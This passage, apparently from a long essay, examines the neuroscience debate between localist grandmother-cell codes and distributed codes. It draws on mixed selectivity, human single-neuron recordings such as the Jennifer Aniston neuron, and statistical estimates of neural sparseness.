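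With only the colour and shape units, a simple readout can make 14 of the 16 possible divisions of the four pairs into rewarded and unrewarded. With three two-valued features and one unit for each, it can make 104 of 256 divisions, and with four features 1,882 of 65,536, which is under 3 percent. If the population's neurons respond to enough different nonlinear mixtures of the features, the readout can make every division. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe such a population as high-dimensional, meaning roughly that many independent coordinates are needed to describe its activity patterns. They argue that a simple readout of highly specialised neurons cannot produce many of the responses that depend on several variables.

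In 2013, Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues reported high-dimensional activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains the result in these terms. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that the dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they were using it.

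In a much larger study, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed recordings from 43 regions of the cortex in mice turning a wheel to centre an image on a screen. Outside the primary sensory areas, most neurons did not fall into functional categories. In every region, simple readouts could separate the activity patterns almost as well as possible. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* adds that neurons rarely duplicated one another's behaviour, and that one neuron's activity seldom reveals which variables it encodes. This is awkward for Roy's widespread localism, which requires each cell to have a meaning independently of the others.

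The mixed-selectivity argument is much less of a problem for Bowers or Page. The *M* unit above is mixed relative to colours and shapes, but relative to coloured shapes it is a dedicated unit for blue squares. Four such units, one per coloured shape, would let a simple readout make all 16 divisions by giving positive weights to the rewarded shapes and negative weights to the others. A grandmother cell likewise responds to a very particular combination of facial features. The argument is therefore against neurons that specialise in single features. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, a December 2025 study of visual area V2, for example, compared real mixed neurons with synthetic ones that each responded to one of three stimulus features.

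Random mixtures also sacrifice some of the generalisation usually credited to distributed codes. Wójcik and colleagues simulated a population whose neurons mixed colour, shape and their combination at random. A readout trained to predict rewards on blue trials performed at chance on green ones. The same test gave very good results in a second simulation, in which neurons responded strongly only to the difference between rewarded and unrewarded pairs. A code that keeps every distinction available thus generalises poorly across the irrelevant ones, and a defender of distributed coding can't claim both advantages in full for the same population.

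Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in monkeys, starting with the animals' first session on the task. Early on, the neurons' preferences looked like the random simulation. By the last stage of learning they had moved towards the second simulation, and readouts of colour and shape had become less accurate while readouts of the reward rule had not. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* had predicted that brains would use mixed codes widely, even where no particular task needs them, because such codes are more reliable. The change in the monkeys was away from mixed codes, though one task in one region can't refute that prediction.

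### How many units, and how unrelated their responses

Bowers's 2009 article distinguished three kinds of distributed code. In dense coding, many units are active for each thing, and each unit responds to unrelated things. In coarse coding, many units are active, but each responds to similar things. In sparse coding, few units are active, and each responds to unrelated things.

Plaut and McClelland objected that this mixes up two dimensions. One is sparsity, which they define as the fraction of neurons that a given thing activates. The other is what they call perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a given neuron are unrelated to each other.

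| | Each unit responds to similar things | Each unit responds to unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| **Many units active** | Coarse | Dense |
| **Few units active** | No name in Bowers's scheme | Sparse |

Page's kind of localist code belongs near the unnamed corner, because the cell for a great-aunt responds mainly to her and somewhat to people who look like her. Plaut and McClelland's example of the sparse corner is the rodent hippocampus, where a neuron can fire in completely different places in two very similar environments. They regard these corners as extremes of a continuous space, and real codes can lie anywhere between them.

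Sparsity is fairly easy to measure once researchers have chosen a threshold for responses. In a table showing which neurons respond to which things, the average fraction of neurons active for each thing equals the average fraction of things to which each neuron responds, because both are the fraction of table entries that contain a response. Perplexity is harder to measure because someone has to judge which things are unrelated. For example, a neuron that fires for a blue square and a green diamond after training seems to respond to two unrelated things, but both may be related because they predict a reward.

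Plaut and McClelland expect the sparseness of a network's code to depend on what the network has to learn. In a systematic task, similar inputs need similar outputs. Reading aloud is mostly systematic. "Hint" and "mint" look and sound alike, for example, and overlapping patterns help a network apply what it learned from one word to the other. Naming faces is unsystematic, because two people who look alike usually have unrelated names. Overlap then causes interference, so networks tend to learn sparser codes. In 2000 Plaut and McClelland admitted that this tendency was "not particularly well documented".

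Roy complained in 2017 that nobody had found a dense code anywhere in the brain. That claim looks too strong for early vision. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites evidence that one class of cells in the primary visual cortex responds to a large fraction of natural images. But those cells are several processing stages away from any that might represent a familiar person, so they don't settle the main dispute.

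### Distinctions finer than a unit

The examples of the tulip and the piece of toast that Plaut and McClelland used against Bowers also support the case for distributed codes, because these codes need no fixed list of subvarieties. Two tulips can produce patterns that mostly overlap and differ in a few units, and learning can increase or reduce the overlap depending on how much the difference matters. A florist's patterns for two varieties would presumably overlap less than other people's.

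It is also hard to decide when a localist network that learns should stop adding units. Many such networks have a setting called vigilance, which determines how badly an input must match the existing units before the network creates a new one. Plaut and McClelland found that they had to tune this setting very carefully. They asked whether a reader who sees the misspelling "Antartica" needs a new unit for it, and whether a customer who finds the salad bar in an unusual place at a Wendy's needs a new subcategory of Wendy's restaurants.

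Bowers answers that people need dedicated units only for classes of things they can identify, which explains the misspelling well. The unit for "Antarctica" can pass its threshold while the letter units register that a C is missing, so the reader recognises the word and notices the mistake.

It works less well for the tulip. If McClelland notices that one flower droops and has a torn petal, and picks it out from the rest the next morning, he has identified it in the ordinary sense of the word. He may have acquired a dedicated unit for that tulip at a glance, but then he would need one for almost everything he notices, and the worry about the number of units returns. Or he may have identified it with a combination of units for tulips, drooping and torn petals. In that case a distributed pattern can identify an individual thing, which is the task for which localists want dedicated units.

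Bowers could restrict "identify" to the immediate recognition of well-learned things, so that picking out the torn tulip wouldn't count. The restricted theory is reasonable and still covers grandmothers and Jennifer Aniston. But it needs a rule for when something has become familiar enough to have its own unit, and researchers have to state that rule before they look for the unit.

### The charge that distributed coding is unfalsifiable

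Localists make a similar complaint about their opponents. If a neuron responds to only one person out of a hundred, a critic can call it part of an extremely sparse distributed code rather than evidence for localism. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, place distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes on one continuum and suggest that researchers describe codes by their sparseness. That is sensible advice for reporting data, but it also means that a neuron would count as part of a distributed code unless it responded to exactly one thing.

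Bowers thought that evidence could contradict a central commitment of parallel distributed processing (PDP), the approach to modelling the mind that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart helped to found. In a passage that Plaut and McClelland quote, he wrote that many researchers consider dense distributed representations a core claim of PDP. If PDP models learned sparse, coarse or local codes, or if modellers changed them to do so to match biology, he wrote, this would be "a falsification of this theoretical assumption".

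Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP had never made the core claim Bowers attributed to it. PDP takes no position on how many units should be active or how similar the things that activate a unit should be. Its principle is to discover representations by training networks instead of stipulating them in advance. They added that most of the researchers Bowers had cited for the claim were localists.

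The record partly supports them. A section of their 2000 comment on Page, published nine years before Bowers's article, argues that learning can produce "localist-like" representations when a task calls for them. So they did not invent this flexibility to escape Bowers's evidence. But they also wrote in 2010 that the brain's representations were unlikely to be localist, and a theory that allows every code gives no reason to expect that.

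Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, repeated the charge in broader terms, describing the view that all knowledge is distributed as a core claim of PDP. He then used the principle of discovery against its proponents. He and his colleagues had found that a PDP model of short-term memory learned distributed codes when it had to recall single items, but localist codes when it had to recall sequences. If the representations that networks learn show why brains are organised as they are, he argued, then localist codes must have advantages in some conditions. This is a fair inference. The finding refutes the claim that trained networks always learn distributed codes, but it does not undermine the method of training networks to see what they learn.

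Plaut and McClelland have a reason for saying that their models make risky predictions. People process words they learned early in life more easily than words they learned late, and networks trained by the standard PDP procedure show the same effect without any added assumption. If people did not show it, that would count against the models. Page could build a localist model with the effect or without it. But the test uses behavioural evidence, which bears on how networks learn, not on whether any neuron in the brain is dedicated to one person.

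### What a distributed theory would have to forbid

Defenders of distributed codes have two standard replies when researchers find a very selective neuron. Plaut and McClelland used both in response to Young and Yamane's 1992 study of monkeys, in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. They argued that the neuron might have been responding to some part of the face that other faces share, and that it might also have responded to untested faces. Both replies are reasonable, but they can be made about any selective neuron in any finite experiment. They protect distributed coding from contrary evidence, much as localists can protect their position by saying that the dedicated neuron is somewhere else. Some versions of distributed coding even predict very selective neurons. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level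 approaches*, mixed selectivity assumes a continuous spectrum of tuning, with a few highly selective cells at one end.

A distributed theory is testable only if it limits how selective a neuron can be within a stated set of things. Suppose the theory is that every neuron in some region responds to at least 20 of the 10,000 people and things a patient knows. A neuron that responds to exactly 20 would have a 98 percent chance of responding to no more than one of 100 randomly chosen pictures, so an ordinary session could hardly provide evidence against the theory. With 5,000 pictures, that chance falls to about 2 in 100,000, and a neuron that responded to only one would be very strong evidence against the theory.

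The distributed theory must also limit the number of exceptions. Fusi says of the mouse results that specialised neurons exist but are "not the rule". If 1 percent of the neurons in the human medial temporal lobe were exceptions, there would be 10 million of them, enough to give each of 10,000 familiar things a thousand dedicated neurons. A complete localist code could therefore exist in a region where 99 percent of neurons were generalists. To rule this out, the theory must hold that there is not even a small population of neurons that each serve to identify one person, which is a claim about what neurons do as well as what they respond to.

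Predictions about learning are easier to test. The tendency that Plaut and McClelland described would be in doubt if brain areas that handle unsystematic tasks, such as connecting faces with names, had denser codes than areas that handle systematic ones. Wójcik and colleagues specified what random and rule-selective populations would look like, so their recordings could have contradicted either description at any stage. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested the prediction that learning makes neurons less redundant, for efficiency, against the prediction that it makes them more redundant by distributing information across them. Redundancy rose in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, as monkeys learned to discriminate between images. This result counts against the efficiency hypothesis,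 but a localist who expects learning to recruit more spare copies would also have predicted it.

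## What a neuron's second response can mean

The neuron that fired to Jennifer Aniston and, a day later, to Lisa Kudrow is hard to interpret because the two actresses have so much in common. Both are blonde women of similar age who starred in the same television series for ten years, and someone who sees one may well think of the other. Almost any theory of why a neuron might fire to two people could therefore explain this case. The table lists eight explanations, how strongly we would expect each under a localist or a distributed code, and an experiment that could isolate it.

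| Why the neuron fired to Kudrow | Under a localist code | Under a distributed code | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wire picked up two neurons | No more or less likely | No more or less likely | Compare the spike shapes for each woman |
| Noise crossed the threshold | No more or less likely | No more or less likely | Show both women many more times |
| Kudrow looks like Aniston | Expected, but weaker than the response to Aniston | Expected, often at similar strength | Show strangers who resemble Aniston |
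| Kudrow reminds the patient of Aniston | Expected, probably after a delay | Possible | Time the two responses |
| Learning has changed the neuron so that it fires to both directly | Unexpected if the responses are equally strong | Expected | Teach a new pair and record before and after |
| The neuron stands for *Friends* | Expected of a unit for the series | Expected of a unit that helps represent each cast member | Show the rest of the cast |
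| The neuron stands for a remembered event involving both | Expected of a unit for the event | Possible | Put each woman in several new stories |
| The neuron serves unrelated things | Unexpected of a dedicated unit | Expected if the code is sparse, less so if it is coarse | Exclude the other explanations, then test many unrelated people |

A few extra pictures would have distinguished between several of these explanations. Matthew Perry was also in *Friends* but doesn't look like Aniston. An unknown lookalike has her face but no connection to the series. Brad Pitt, her former husband, is closely associated with her but appeared in only one episode. Any explanation also has to account for why the neuron didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with Pitt, which is equally odd whether the neuron stands for Aniston or for *Friends*.

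### Recording errors and chance

A multi-unit that responds to two related people may contain a separate neuron for each. Rey and colleagues recorded a multi-unit that responded to a picture of the patient and to a picture of his daughter.

Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, tested whether units that responded to several pictures were mixing spikes from different neurons. They showed six patients about 100 pictures, then repeated a smaller set of about 15, including those that had evoked responses, 25 to 35 times each. Of the 81 units that responded, 37 responded to more than one picture, which gave 208 pairs of pictures that drove the same unit. The unit's average spike shape differed significantly between the two pictures in only five of those pairs. This test could miss a mixture of two neurons with very similar spikes,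 but the many repetitions make it unlikely that most of the responses arose by chance.

*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) also provides indirect evidence about mixtures. The study examined 72 wires that had each picked up at least two responsive units. The things that units on the same wire responded to were no more closely associated than other pairs. If researchers mistake two neighbouring neurons for one, the apparent neuron will therefore usually respond to unrelated things. This makes a mixture an unlikely explanation of the response to Kudrow, but a more serious concern for responses to unrelated things, which would be the strongest evidence against localism.

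### People who look alike

In Page's example, a cell for a great-aunt also fires somewhat to a grandmother who resembles her, so localists expect some responses to lookalikes. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated how often likeness explains a second response by showing 12 patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 102 of them to more than one person, typically two or three.

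To measure likeness, the researchers used an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map so that faces the network represented similarly were close together. They then looked for regions of the map where a neuron's responses were stronger than when shuffled among the photographs. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred people were in the same region. These regions covered roughly 2 to 10 percent of the map. The regions also predicted responses to new, unfamiliar faces, which the patients could not have associated with anyone.

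A localist unit would also have a region on this map, but its firing should peak at a familiar person. The neurons with a single region fired about as much to preferred celebrities the patient didn't know as to those the patient did. We'd expect this from a coarse distributed code, in which each unit responds to many similar things. Page could accept such a code as an earlier stage that feeds dedicated units, and the timing is consistent with that. The single-region neurons began to respond about 264 milliseconds after a face appeared, while neurons that favoured one person took 438.

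Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticised this study for using a lenient threshold and showing each photograph only once. The single showings matter less because each person appeared in ten photographs. But the initial test for a preference had a 5 percent error rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would have passed it by chance, and only 155 passed both that test and a further threshold. The group result is hard to attribute to chance, though many of the individual neurons may be false positives. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that 438 milliseconds is too late for visual perception, but that figure is for the neurons that favoured one person, not the region neurons.

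Their objection about association is harder to answer. People who look alike are often connected in other ways, and likeness and association correlated at 0.40 when five of the patients rated the celebrities. Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two for 62 neurons that favoured several people. Likeness alone explained the preferences of 16, association alone explained 6, both applied to 21, and neither applied to 19. This suggests that likeness accounts for some second responses that researchers had attributed to association, but the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations for 21 neurons.

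Other senses have the same problem. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells, that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word. The neuron also responded to the smell of anise, which resembles liquorice and is an ingredient of liquorice sweets. A newer map of objects doesn't solve the problem either, because objects that are close together on it tend to be alike in both appearance and meaning. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this map from recorded responses in the visual cortex, and again found neurons in the medial temporal lobe that fired to objects in one region of the map.

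### Associations, new and old

To test association by itself, researchers can create one between things that have nothing in common. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, looked for neurons that fired to one picture, such as a person, but not to another, such as a landmark. They then made a composite picture of the person in front of the landmark. Patients learned several such pairs, usually within two or three rounds, and the researchers compared the neurons' responses to the separate pictures before and after learning.

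One neuron in the hippocampus fired 13.1 times a second to a member of the patient's family and 3.6 times a second to the Eiffel Tower, about its background rate. After the patient had seen the relative at the Eiffel Tower once, the neuron fired 7.6 times a second to the tower alone. Its average response to other landmarks didn't rise. Across 14 patients, 51 units responded to a person or landmark before learning. After learning, 21 of them (41 percent) began responding selectively to the person or landmark newly paired with the first, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

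A second response can therefore develop within minutes, even when the two things don't look alike or belong to the same category. A localist can explain this by saying that the tower reminded the patient of the relative, which activated the relative's neuron, while a defender of distributed coding can say that the neuron had joined the group that represents the tower.

Ison and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by timing the responses, since being reminded of something should take extra time. Eight of the 21 units responded significantly later to the new partner, as the reminder explanation predicts. The other 13 showed no significant delay, and the researchers concluded that learning had changed what these units responded to directly. But a delay could have gone undetected, and some reminders may be very fast, so 13 is best read as an upper limit on the number of units that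 changed in this way.

Of the 562 units that had not responded to any picture before learning, only three changed their response to a pair more than to the other pictures. The brain seemed to store a new pair, such as "my relative at the Eiffel Tower", more often by extending existing responses than by recruiting a new neuron, although a small sample could easily have missed newly dedicated neurons.

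De Falco and colleagues studied associations that patients had formed before they came to the hospital. They analysed 99 sessions with 49 patients and found 261 units that responded to more than one picture. To measure association, they asked some patients to rate how related the pictures were, and for the full set they counted how often two names appeared together on web pages. Pairs of pictures that drove the same unit were more strongly associated than other pairs by both measures. One neuron fired to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

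The researchers also checked whether visual similarity between the pictures could explain the result, and concluded that it couldn't. But they compared small greyscale images mainly pixel by pixel, which can miss the resemblance between two photographs of the same face taken from different angles. The face network that Cao and colleagues used is a better measure of that resemblance.

De Falco and colleagues say that when a neuron responds to several things, those things are typically related, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. A neuron that responded to one picture had about a 4 percent chance of responding to another that was strongly associated with it, and about a 1 percent chance if the association was weak. If five of the other 99 pictures in a session were strongly associated with Aniston and 94 only weakly, an Aniston neuron would give an average of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 responses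 to the strongly associated pictures and 94 × 0.01 = 0.94 to the others. Although the neuron would be four times as likely to respond to any given strongly associated picture, over 80 percent of its second responses would be to weakly associated ones. Some of those may have private connections that web pages don't reveal, such as a film the patient saw with a friend.

Based on the same figures, the response to Kudrow is roughly four times as likely if association influences the code as it would be if every pair had a 1 percent chance. That counts against a code that assigns neurons to people at random. It does little to distinguish localism from a distributed code in which related people share neurons, because both predict more responses to associates.

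### Equal or graded responses

How strongly a neuron responds to a second stimulus is more informative than whether it responds at all. In Bowers's account, the brain recognises someone when that person's neuron passes a threshold. If a neuron fires equally to Kudrow and Aniston, it will pass the threshold for both or for neither, so the brain can't use it to distinguish them.

Most second responses in the 2018 recordings were of this kind. The two responses differed significantly in strength in only 14 percent of the 208 pairs. For 29 of the 37 units, a decoder given the spike count from a single showing couldn't tell apart the pictures the unit responded to. One unit responded about equally to a Boeing airliner, the inside of an aircraft cabin, and Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the comedy *Airplane!* Rey and colleagues concluded that once a neuron has taken on an association, it no longer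 identifies the thing it first responded to, and only a group of neurons can do so. They regard this as evidence against grandmother cells.

The 14 percent figure depends heavily on a few units. Thirty of the 37 units responded to two, three or four pictures each, and together they account for only 70 pairs. The other seven must have accounted for 138 of the 208 pairs. The count of 29 units out of 37 avoids this problem because it includes each unit only once, and it supports the same conclusion.

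A localist could reply that the Nielsen unit is dedicated to the film *Airplane!*, or that it is one of the shared neurons that localism permits, while dedicated neurons elsewhere do the identifying. Both replies are possible, and 44 of the 81 responsive units responded to only one picture in the small set. But a localist who gives either reply cannot also describe the unit as a Leslie Nielsen neuron that responds more weakly to related things.

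A neuron's responses to two associated items differ in strength more often when the association is newly learned. Rey and colleagues reported a difference in 71 percent of the cases in the Eiffel Tower experiment, compared with 10 percent of the strongly associated pairs that patients already knew. The responses may become more equal as the association gets older, but nobody has followed the same human neuron for long enough to check, because the electrodes stay in for only a week or two.

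Equal firing can also mean that a neuron's response doesn't depend on which image of a person is shown. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) repeatedly presented patients with pictures of the same people and with their written and spoken names. They could tell from a neuron's responses which picture of a person the patient had seen in only a minority of cases, though responses to names differed from responses to pictures more often. A neuron dedicated to one person should respond this way, but equal responses don't show that a neuron is dedicated to one person, because neurons also respond equally to separate things that are associated.

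Some researchers doubt that these neurons are all-or-none. Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units while 25 patients saw ten pictures from each of ten categories, such as birds and musical instruments (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 2019). Of the responsive units in the hippocampus, 57 percent responded to only one of the 100 pictures. When a unit responded to several pictures, they were often from the same category. Reber and colleagues suggest that neurons may have "semantic tuning curves", firing gradually less as things become less related in meaning. They warn that strict response criteria can make such neurons look all-or-none.

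The 2018 recordings provide some evidence against this. The researchers measured the strength of every response, and responsive units had almost no response to most of the ineffective pictures. But they had not chosen those pictures to form a series from closely to distantly related. Testing for a tuning curve would require such a series for a particular neuron, for instance from Aniston's co-stars to actors she has never worked with. A gradual decline from a single peak would be consistent with both Page's localism and a coarse distributed code. Equal firing to several people followed by a sharp drop would be harder for Page to explain, unless those people formed a category with its own unit.

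### A television series or a shared event

If the Aniston neuron stood for *Friends*, it should respond to the rest of the cast. Related neurons often don't respond to everyone in such a group. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe one that fired to several photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in the *Rocky* films, and Stallone played Rocky. De Falco and colleagues found more generally that, even among pictures from one category, such as actors, pairs that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs.

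A narrower category, such as "Rocky's opponents", would include Mr. T and Lundgren but exclude Stallone. To test it, researchers would have to show the patient another opponent, such as Carl Weathers's character.

A neuron might instead stand for a particular event, such as an evening the patient spent watching the series. It should then respond to Aniston as part of that event but not in unrelated circumstances. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested this idea with invented stories in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and Chan compliments the narrator's shirt. Each session had two main characters or places, with two stories about each.

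Of the 737 units, 33 distinguished between the two characters or places while patients learned the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same character or place. The researchers could also analyse 22 units while patients retold the stories, and none of these responded differently to the two stories. A decoder using all the units in a session identified the character or place with 84 percent accuracy but the story with only 46 percent, when guessing would have achieved 50. Neurons that stand for single events must therefore be uncommon in these regions, or their responses must take longer than one session to form.

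The brain can also connect two things without a neuron that responds to both. Kunz, Staresina and colleagues (2024), in *Ripple-locked coactivity of stimulus-specific neurons and human associative memory*, had patients learn where eight objects belonged in a virtual landscape. Some neurons responded to particular objects and others to particular places. As patients learned, the neurons for an object and its location began to fire together around ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. A localist could therefore explain associative memory, such as an association between Aniston and Kudrow, by proposing that separate neurons fire together. This does not explain the neuron that responded equally to a Boeing and Leslie Nielsen.

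### Responses to unrelated things

If the code is sparse and distributed, some neurons should help represent unrelated things, which a dedicated unit should not do. Among the 62 face neurons that the researchers classified, the best candidates are the 19 (31 percent) whose preferred people neither looked alike nor had a measured association. Some of the 19 are probably false positives, since a neuron that passes the tests by chance will usually seem to prefer unrelated people. Others may reflect private associations that the ratings missed.

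Experiments with objects gave a similar result. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, showed patients 500 pictures from 50 categories and found 82 neurons that responded to several categories. For 45 of them, the preferred categories were in one region of a map of visual features, but for the other 37 they were in separate places. Spike sorting isolated the 82 neurons as well as it isolated neurons that responded to one category, so poor sorting is unlikely to explain why they responded to several. Visual similarity can't explain the responses of the 37 neurons, but associations between the categories might.

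The next step is to test such neurons again with many repetitions, ask the patient whether the pictures that triggered a response are connected, and present the names as well. If a neuron still responded equally strongly and quickly to two unconnected people, in both pictures and names, that would be strong evidence that it is not dedicated to either. It would be weaker evidence against localism as a whole, because localists allow for shared neurons alongside dedicated ones.

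### Place cells in different rooms

Place cells are the hardest case for localism because their unrelated responses are well established. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus might fire in the north corner of one room and beside the door of another. The two spots need not look alike, and the rat need not have learned any connection between them. Rey and colleagues note that many studies of rodents and monkeys have found hippocampal neurons whose responses change with the environment or the task.

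A localist can reply that the cell is localist within each room. While the rat is in the first room, the cell fires only in the north corner, and a later neuron could identify that corner from this cell alone. The reply is reasonable because whether a code is localist depends on the set of entities being considered, and "places in this room" is a valid set.

But the rat knows more than one room. If the set includes the places in both rooms, the cell's firing could mean either the corner or the door. A later neuron needs information from other cells about which room the rat is in, so a combination of units identifies the place. If the rat knew 50 rooms and the cell fired in one spot in each of ten of them, its firing would leave ten possibilities. Such a cell doesn't meet Bowers's 2009 definition, because it helps to represent ten familiar places instead of coding for one.

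The reply also risks making almost any code localist. Take the distributed code from the beginning, in which three on-off units represent eight people. One person turns on only the first unit, and another turns on only the second and third. In a group of just these two, the first unit is dedicated to one person and the other two units to the other. Two more pairs work in the same way, and the person who turns on all three units can be in a group alone. This leaves out only the person who turns on no units. Choosing the groups to suit the responses has made a textbook distributed code localist for seven of the eight people.

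To avoid this, the localist has to define the contexts without looking at the neuron's responses, and show that later neurons use its output differently in each context. Rooms meet the first condition, because an experimenter can tell them apart by sight. Even so, the localist no longer claims that each familiar place has its own unit, only that each place has its own unit among the places in one room.

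The reply helps even less with the human neurons. The face neurons gave their unrelated responses in a single session, while the patient stayed in the same bed and did the same task. A localist might say that each celebrity calls up a different mental context, but then the contexts would depend on the people the neuron is supposed to identify. And when researchers changed the context with new stories, 32 of the 33 neurons kept responding in the same way.

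## What counting responses shows

A neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston and to none of 100 other pictures could still respond to hundreds of other things the patient knows, because 100 pictures are a small sample of what a person knows. Suppose the neuron responds to a fraction *a* of all the things the patient knows, and the pictures are a random sample of them. The chance that it responds to none of the 100 is (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5 percent when *a* is 0.0295. An experimenter can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the neuron responds to less than about 3 percent of things. If the patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, that could still be about 600 of them.

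Testing the same neuron with more pictures lowers the limit on how many things it might respond to, but only slowly. Lowering that limit from 600 to 20 would take about 3,000 pictures. If each were shown six times for one second, as in the 2005 study, the patient would have to watch for five hours. Researchers have instead combined the responses of many neurons, which can show how selective they are on average.

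### From many neurons to one estimate

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated sparseness, the fraction of things to which a neuron responds above a threshold. The Treves-Rolls index, another measure of sparseness, uses firing rates without a threshold and can be far higher for the same neuron. A strict grandmother-cell code for 20,000 things has a sparseness of 1/20,000, or 0.005 percent. Waydo and colleagues assumed that a neuron either responds or doesn't, that neurons respond independently of one another for a given picture, and that all neurons have the same sparseness *a*.

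If a neuron sees *S* pictures, the probability that it responds to exactly *s* of them is then

[*S*! / (*s*! (*S* − *s*)!)] × *a*ˢ × (1 − *a*)ˢ′, where *s*′ = *S* − *s*.

The part in square brackets counts the ways of choosing which *s* pictures get a response. The researchers treated every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the recording, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each value was after it. For a neuron that responds to 1 of 100 pictures, the most probable value is 1 percent, but 0.5 percent and 2 percent are each over 70 percent as probable as 1 percent.

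One neuron's curve is therefore very wide. But forty neurons that all fail to respond to the same pictures are much stronger evidence of low sparseness than one neuron. So Waydo and colleagues calculated one curve per session from the number of units that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that at least one unit responded to.

They did this for 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the threshold at five standard deviations above background, the average of the 34 curves peaked at 0.23 percent and had a mean of 0.54 percent. They concluded that the true sparseness most likely lay between 0.2 and 1 percent. An adult may recognise 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. At 0.54 percent, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and each kind of object would activate about 5 million of the region's billion neurons.

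These figures depend on the threshold. At three standard deviations the mean rises to 1.2 percent, which more than doubles the number of things each neuron responds to. Responses look even broader when counted in other ways. *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Valdez, Papesh and colleagues, 2015) reports that 28 percent of hippocampal neurons encoded several objects and 18 percent encoded only one, under what they describe as realistic viewing conditions.

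### How badly a strict one-response code does

A typical session in the data had 42 units and 88 pictures, or 3,696 unit-picture pairs. If every unit responded to exactly one of 20,000 things, the expected number of responses per session would be 3,696/20,000, or about 0.2, so researchers would see one responsive unit every five or six sessions. Waydo and colleagues saw an average of 7.9 responsive units per session, about forty times as many. Some units combine signals from several neurons, but even 2.5 neurons per unit would raise the expected number only to about 0.5.

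That is overwhelming evidence against the combination of a strict code and random pictures. A localist can keep the code by denying that the pictures were random, because the researchers chose familiar things and the brain may dedicate more neurons to those. To produce 7.9 responsive units, 19 percent of all units would have to be dedicated to the 88 things pictured, about 43 times an even share for each. This is more plausible for someone the patient knows well, such as a daughter, than for a landmark such as the Taj Mahal.

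Another possibility is that these neurons track what the patient has seen recently. Waydo and colleagues considered this and suggested that a neuron might then respond to one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things the system is tracking. The numbers fit surprisingly well. If the system tracked about 470 things, including all 88 pictures, 42 units that each responded to one thing would give 7.9 responses per session.

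But neither explanation accounts for why many units responded to more than one picture. The average session had 7.9 responsive units, which together responded to 16.4 different pictures, or at least two per unit on average. Page and Bowers can explain the extra responses as weaker responses to similar things, provided these are strong enough to cross the threshold. Counting responses can't test this, because any response above the threshold counts as one, whether it is weak or maximal.

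According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers also objected in 2009 that the analysis behind the estimate of 50 to 150 things was consistent with all those things being the same person. They replied that sparseness is the proportion of *distinct* things that drive a neuron. If each neuron responded to just one, a sparseness of at least 0.2 percent would mean at most 1/0.002 = 500 things to respond to, which they considered far too few. Their reply is correct for Waydo and colleagues' calculation, though a localist who thinks the neurons track recent things could accept 500. The reply also assumes that every neuron has the same sparseness, which fits the data badly.

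### One sparseness or several

No single sparseness value makes the model of Waydo and colleagues match both the number of responsive units and the number of pictures that drive a unit, because the real responses are concentrated in fewer units than the model allows. Waydo and colleagues thought that the model agreed very well with the recordings, but at a sparseness of 0.54 percent it predicts 15.9 responsive units per session, twice as many as they found. Collins and Jin pointed out that a value of 0.23 percent lowers the prediction to 7.7 units, but then only 8.1 pictures per session should drive a unit, half the actual number.

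Collins and Jin expected dedicated neurons to work alongside neurons with a distributed code, and proposed two populations. Using the 2005 recordings, they estimated that about 5 percent of the neurons responded to 4 percent of things, and the other 95 percent to only 0.023 percent. One weakness of their calculation is that they treated 51 of the 132 responsive units as having responded to just one picture, but the 2005 study had picked out those 51 because they responded consistently across different views, and eight of them responded to two people or things.

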